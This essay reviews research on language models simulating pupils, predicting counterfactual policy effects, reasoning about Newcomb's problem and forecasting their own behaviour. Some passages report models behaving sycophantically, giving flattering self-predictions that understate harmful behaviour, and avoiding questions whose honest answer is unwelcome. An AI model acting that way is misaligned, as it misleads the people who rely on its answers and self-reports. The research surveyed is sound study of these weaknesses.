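Teachers can practise on simulated pupils, but a good simulated pupil has to keep making its mistake until somebody addresses the reason for it. Suppose a pupil calculates 82 − 25 as 63 because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column (5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 2 = 6). Feedback about borrowing from the tens column should help him reach 57, but advice about an unrelated mistake should not.

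Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven open models a wrong answer to defend and then one of three kinds of feedback. The feedback addressed the real misconception, addressed a different one, or merely said that the answer was wrong. They measured how selectively the simulated pupil changed to the correct answer:

selectivity = rate after relevant feedback − average of the other two rates

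On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after relevant feedback, 94% after irrelevant feedback and 93% when told only that it was wrong, so its selectivity was about 2 points. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B switched 73%, 68% and 59% of the time, so its selectivity was about 9 points. Llama was slightly more convincing as a pupil, partly because it was less able to solve the problems without help.

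The test is somewhat unfair to the models. The prompt gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, and a real pupil may also spot a slip after hearing that an answer is wrong. Even so, a 94% success rate after irrelevant advice is implausible. Do and colleagues also had models explain the wrong answer before any feedback. Several gave explanations that matched the misconception well, then dropped it as soon as they received feedback. Like the models in SimpleToM, they could describe a belief but didn't keep acting on it.

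Training helped much more than prompting. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on examples of pupils who changed their minds selectively raised its selectivity on the arithmetic problems by 55.5 points. Some of the benefit carried over to a different set of maths questions.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils whose prompts spelled out what they knew and misunderstood. They analysed 130 conversations with human teachers, all chosen because the pupil had departed from its profile at least once. In a subtraction lesson, 66.9% of these departures involved knowing too much, and another 12.4% involved recognising or learning from a mistake the pupil was supposed to keep making. In a simpler lesson on addition, the figures were 36.5% and 7.7%, so knowing or learning too much wasn't always the main problem.

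Xu and colleagues then tested whether the same questions would cause the failures again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original subtraction pupil, broke its profile 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's question. The rate was 90.0% when the prompt included the earlier conversation, and 70.0% when the model replayed the conversation with its own new replies. These rates apply only to questions that had already caused leakage, but the comparison suggests that single-question tests make simulated pupils look more reliable than they are.

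More capable models generally broke their profiles less often, whereas Do and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were worse at simulating pupils. The prompts may explain the difference. A capable model can follow a misconception that the prompt describes, but its ability to solve the problem interferes when the prompt gives only a wrong answer. More reasoning didn't help in either study. GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversations with high reasoning effort than with none.

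*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a broadly capable model behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. The paper proposes specifying exactly what the simulated pupil knows, but does not test whether this keeps the model's other knowledge from leaking into the pupil's answers.

### Opponents and other models

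Games could combine a changed rule with a false belief. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff, first in the usual game and then with a fine of 3 for defecting.

| Choice | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | With fine, opponent cooperates | With fine, opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
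| Defect | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Suppose a tester adds a fine for defecting that makes cooperating the better choice. The tester tells the model about the fine but says that its opponent, a program that maximises its own payoff, has no information about it. The opponent should then defect, but a model that wrongly treats its own knowledge of the fine as shared will predict that the opponent cooperates.

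"Defect" is also the famous answer to the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that overlooked the fine would be right by accident. The tester would also need to ask about an informed opponent, which should cooperate. Using a program as the opponent matters because people don't always maximise their payoffs, so a wrong prediction about a person could come from the rationality assumption rather than from misjudging what the person believes.

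A convenient way to test simulated ignorance would be to ask a new model how an older one would answer a question about an event that happened after the older model's training ended, then run the older model to check. The results on forecasting suggest that the new model's predictions would often include information that the older model lacks.

### When patterns in data are enough

A model can sometimes predict what a person will do without reasoning from that person's beliefs. Liu and colleagues note that simple machine-learning models fitted to people's choices between gambles can predict such choices well. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small model trained only on arithmetic. Its internal states predicted people's choices best when the probabilities and values in its training problems occurred about as often as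 they do in real life. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulated pupil on the records of one real learner, so the model can pick up the learner's mistakes from the data instead of deriving them from a description.

Poor results on base-9 arithmetic or with swapped operators don't imply that a model will predict ordinary people badly. Predicting that a shopper will pay takes far fewer steps than those tasks, and the training text contains many examples of shoppers.

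Yet the models in SimpleToM made mistakes even though the familiar pattern gave the right answer. Someone who carries chips to a cashier normally pays for them, and a model that skipped the sentence about mould would have no reason to predict otherwise, so knowing the hidden fact made the prediction worse. This kind of failure does carry over from the rule-change tests, and so does part of the remedy, since reminding the models what the character knew helped much as worked examples did in base 9.

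Patterns in text are least useful when a belief is rare. If Mary believes that the shop gives away any can with a dented lid, few texts describe what such a person does, so the model has to work it out from the belief. Tests could include more such beliefs, paired with common ones that require equally long reasoning. A model that correctly predicted only the people with common beliefs would probably be relying on patterns, and its accuracy on those people would be little evidence of how well it could predict someone with unusual beliefs.

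## Reasoning about policies

A policy is a rule for acting across situations, such as "fine every parent who collects a child late" for a daycare centre or "choose the safer option when in doubt" for a person. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) represents an agent's policy as π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s.

Anyone comparing two policies has to work out what would happen under each, and at least one of them is hypothetical because at most one can be in force. With a public policy, much of the difficulty is predicting how other people would respond. An agent considering its own policy has to suppose that it acts in a way it may never act.

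### What would have happened without the policy

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested language models on 40 real cases from economics and social science, most of them public policies. For each case, a published study had estimated an effect with a credible method, such as a randomised trial. In 26 of the cases, the model had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same if the policy had not existed. This premise contradicts what the model knows, because the policy did exist.

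The cases are grouped as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive, depending on what an informed layperson would expect. An obvious case is that expanding public health insurance makes people use more healthcare. The effect of welfare reform on employment is ambiguous, since there are good arguments for either direction. A counter-intuitive case is that fining parents for collecting their children late from Israeli daycare centres made them late more often, apparently because they came to see lateness as something they could pay for.

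GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question ten times with each of five prompts. On 26 of the cases, they were right 68.2% of the time when the finding was obvious, 72.9% when it was ambiguous and 69.0% when it was counter-intuitive. They were right 98.7% of the time on the other 14, but those were yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always "no", so a model could have done just as well by tending to answer "no".

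The three groups differ so little because these averages combine all five prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each prompt.

| Prompt | All 26 cases | 8 counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Chain of thought | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Chain of thought with set headings | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| Some analysts see no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

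Chain of thought raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases and 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. Judging from the published averages, accuracy on the obvious cases rose from roughly 70% to at least 96%, and most of the remaining errors were on counter-intuitive cases. In He's view, an intuitive belief influences the first step of the reasoning, and the later steps only partly overcome it.

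The last two prompts lowered accuracy partly because "no significant change" was never the right answer in these 26 cases, so anything that makes a model more cautious will lower its score. With the econometrician prompt, 65% of the errors were "no significant change", which is often a sensible answer in real policy analysis.

### The daycare fine, step by step

The daycare case was one of the two hardest, with 39% accuracy. The fine increased lateness, so lateness would have been lower without it, and the correct answer is "decrease". The table shows how a model could reach each answer.

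| What the model thinks the fine did | World the model answers about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Increased lateness | Without the fine | Decrease (correct) |
| Increased lateness | With the fine | Increase |
| Reduced lateness | Without the fine | Increase |
| Reduced lateness | With the fine | Decrease (correct by accident) |

A model can answer wrongly because it is mistaken about fines or because it ignores the premise, but a model that makes both mistakes gets the right answer.

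The models probably often ignored the premise. Without chain of thought, they got more than a quarter of the obvious cases wrong, and few can have believed, for example, that Australia's 1996 gun buyback increased gun violence. Across the 26 cases, when the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". We would expect this if the models described the policy's real effect instead of what would have happened without it.

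The question's wording may have contributed too. California began a large tobacco control programme in 1988, when smoking was already declining across the country. Without the programme, people would have smoked more than they actually did, but probably still less than before. The expected answer, "increase", is right only if the comparison is with what actually happened, and the question doesn't specify that.

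If chain of thought mainly helped models answer about the intended world, it would improve accuracy most on obvious cases and less on counter-intuitive ones, where it would also turn some accidentally correct answers into wrong ones. The smaller gain on counter-intuitive cases is therefore good evidence that models sometimes held the intuitive but false belief, but weaker evidence that this belief distorted their reasoning. Asking models separately whether the fine increased or reduced lateness would distinguish a false belief from a failure to apply the premise.

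GPT-5.2 largely avoided this trouble. It got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive cases right, compared with 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.2% for GPT-4.1.

### Could the models have known the results?

All 40 studies were prominent enough that their findings were probably in the models' training data, so GPT-5.2 may have recalled them instead of working them out. The paper finds no relationship between accuracy and how often a study had been cited, and concludes that the models had learned the findings but failed to reason with them. The lack of a relationship across only 40 cases is weak evidence for that conclusion. The test also didn't include questions about what the studies had found, which would have shown directly whether the models had learned the findings.

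In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a GPT model on a larger set of published results, 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics experiments. The model read a description of each experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. Its accuracy averaged 78%. Over repeated attempts, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially hard. The daycare fine also changed a social norm, so the two studies may have found the same weakness.

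GPT-4 also did well on survey experiments, in which people respond to a text or a question. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans. The resulting predictions for 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

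The best way to rule out a model remembering the results is to use studies whose results came out after its training data ends. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used plans that economists had registered before running their studies, almost all of which were randomised trials. The models had to predict the size of each effect from the plan alone, without web access.

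GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions about 21 papers that appeared from May 2026 onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people). If test scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, a typical prediction would miss the effect by about 5 points.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because most effects in economics are small. A fairer measure is how much better the model did than a simple rule. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and reported effects.

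| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's error was about 39% lower than that of the better simple rule. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies, which no forecaster could predict. After Vivalt subtracted this part, for the questions where that was possible, Astra's advantage rose to about 55%. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. For five of the six models, ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

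Memory is unlikely to explain these results. The models had to report any result they recognised. They reported none for the papers in the study, though they did recognise some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. Astra still beat the simple rule after Vivalt removed the ten papers Astra had predicted best. A plan may give hints, since researchers usually write down what they expect to find, but removing papers whose plans contained pilot or hypothetical results made little difference.

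These forecasts don't test whether a model can override what it knows, because a trial with no results yet doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. He's questions, by contrast, require the model to imagine the removal of a policy it has read about. Together, the two studies suggest that current models can predict many policy effects they haven't seen, but they don't show how well the same models would reason about removing a familiar policy.

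When no randomised trial exists, testers have to estimate what would have happened without a policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes such a test, based on rule changes to the crowdsourced fact-checking feature of the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model fitted to earlier activity estimates what activity would have been without each change. If actual activity is more than 20% above or below the estimate, the correct answer is "increase" or "decrease", and otherwise it is "stable". For example, if the estimate is 100 notes a day and users wrote 125, the answer is "increase", but it would be "stable" if the estimate were 105. An error in the statistical model can therefore make a good forecast look wrong.

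### Newcomb's problem

When reasoning about a public policy, it is usually clear what to hold fixed. The fine, for example, can't have changed anything that happened before the centres introduced it. What to hold fixed can be much less clear when an agent considers its own choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026).

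Suppose an agent sees a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

If the agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor probably expected this, and the expected value is:

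0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If it takes both, the opaque box is probably empty:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

By this calculation, the agent should take one box. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted.

| Choice | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
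|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more in either column. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that the principle of dominance conflicts with maximising expected utility. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because it treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

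Newcomb's problem again raises Goodman's question of which facts to hold fixed when supposing something false. Someone who has decided to take one box and supposes that they take both must decide whether the million is still in the opaque box. Causal decision theory holds the contents fixed, while evidential decision theory lets them change with the choice.

It also matters whether the agent is choosing an action or a policy. A tester could build a predictor for a language model by running the model on the same prompt beforehand and filling the opaque box only if that first run took one box. If the model takes one box with probability p, its average winnings are:

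$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

A model that always took one box would win $1,000,000, and one that did so 90% of the time would average $900,100. The best policy is therefore to take one box every time, although taking both would have added $1,000 in any single run. If an agent could commit before the prediction, causal decision theory would also recommend committing to one box, because the commitment would then influence the prediction.

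### Understanding a theory and favouring it

Because philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, a model's answer to it isn't a good measure of ability. In a 2024 dataset now called DTBench, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and his colleagues separated questions about competence from questions about attitude. For example, the question of what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem has a correct answer, which a model can know even if it favours another theory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the dataset contains 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers and 130 questions about attitude, such as whether the model recommends taking one box.

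By August 2026, the best models had almost reached the maximum score on the competence questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, where guessing would score 40%. The questions involve accurate predictions of the model's own behaviour and interactions with near copies of it, situations that few texts describe. Strong models can therefore reason well inside some unusual hypotheticals when the question states the relevant facts.

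The score doesn't show which theory Fable 5 favours, or what it would do if it actually faced the boxes.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

To choose between policies for itself, an agent needs some idea of what it would do in situations it hasn't met. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second letter of what it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the answer is "u". The researchers then gave it the prompt itself in a separate conversation to see what it actually wrote. The model had to make its prediction without chain of thought, so it couldn't write out the continuation first.

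GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of that behaviour, it reached 49.4% on kinds of prompt the training hadn't included. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict each other's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model making the prediction | About GPT-4o | About Llama 3.1 70B |
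|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6 | 48.5 |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, though both had been trained on the same examples. GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, so general ability can't explain why Llama was better at predicting Llama's behaviour. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old, although that training included no predictions.

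Binder and colleagues suspect that the models partly work out what they would write and then pick out the second letter. This would explain why they failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict, for example, whether a film review they wrote would be positive. They also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

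Models also predict their own individual answers better than the rules they will follow. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models could predict their own outputs fairly well, but did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable decision rules they would follow.

Newer models can sometimes predict choices that they reach only after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues gave models 196 ethical dilemmas on which other models had disagreed. They recorded each model's choices over ten attempts with chain of thought, then asked it to predict those choices without reasoning first. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were, so it could anticipate to some extent that reasoning would change its answers. Across this and three other tasks, a model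 usually predicted its own behavior better than other models did.

### Predicting behaviour across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a much more negative conclusion. For each academic subject, they measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. Then they had the models predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and a model's real behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

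| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves were no more useful than their answers about AI agents in general, and they were more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, but it sometimes did. Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

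These results are compatible with the more positive ones because the tasks differ. A model may work out a short answer to one prompt internally, but no single calculation contains the rate at which it behaves a certain way over hundreds of prompts. To report that rate, the model would need to have learned it as a fact, and its training text contains far more about AI assistants in general than about that particular model. Blandfort and Pawar tried to supply the missing facts by training each of four models on records of its own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

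The negative result matters more for policies, because a policy covers many situations. It also suggests a practical remedy: measuring the behavior of similar models instead of asking the model about itself.

### Stated and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which appear in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in response to general prompts with the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews such studies and reports substantial differences between stated and revealed preferences. It also notes that models' values can look more or less consistent depending on how researchers ask about them.

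*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, rather than only answer questions about detailed scenarios. All 20 had similar preferences, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. This similarity may explain why asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking a model about itself, since a general description of AI assistants would predict any one model's choices fairly well.

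DTBench's attitude questions measure stated preferences, and a model that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem might still take both when it plays. Running the model once beforehand and using its choice as the prediction would test this with little extra compute. The test would be more informative if the prompt described the boxes without naming Newcomb, since a model may have learned what to say about his problem.

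### From predicting effects to choosing a policy

Choosing a policy requires more than predicting one effect. Someone deciding whether a daycare centre should fine late parents would have to:

1. Identify who would react, including parents and staff.
2. Predict what they would do.
3. Work out how this would affect lateness, costs and anything else that matters.
4. Repeat this for the alternatives, such as a much larger fine.
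5. Decide which set of results is best.

He's and Vivalt's questions test only the third step, one outcome at a time. A model could answer correctly after misjudging the parents' motives, or by remembering a similar study. *GPS-Bench* (2026) is designed to score the first three steps separately. It reconstructs from public records what the people and institutions involved knew before a decision, then tests predictions of their actions and the effects. Separate scores would show at which step a forecast went wrong.

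None of these tests measures whether a model picks the best of several policies. Comparing a fine with no fine doesn't show how a model would reason about a larger one, which might deter parents after all. Removing a policy can also have a different result from never having had it. In the daycare experiment, parents kept arriving late more often than before the fine, even after the centres dropped it. A model might therefore correctly describe a world without the fine but still give bad advice about abolishing it.

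The final step often has no correct answer, because it depends on how much people value each result. Testers can still check whether a model's judgements are consistent, as Cooper and colleagues do with 567 sets of questions about probabilities and preferences. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two things both happening than to one of them happening. The best models still make such errors. But consistency is a low standard for policy advice, since a model that always predicted that fines reduce lateness would pass the check and still recommend the wrong policy to the daycare centre.
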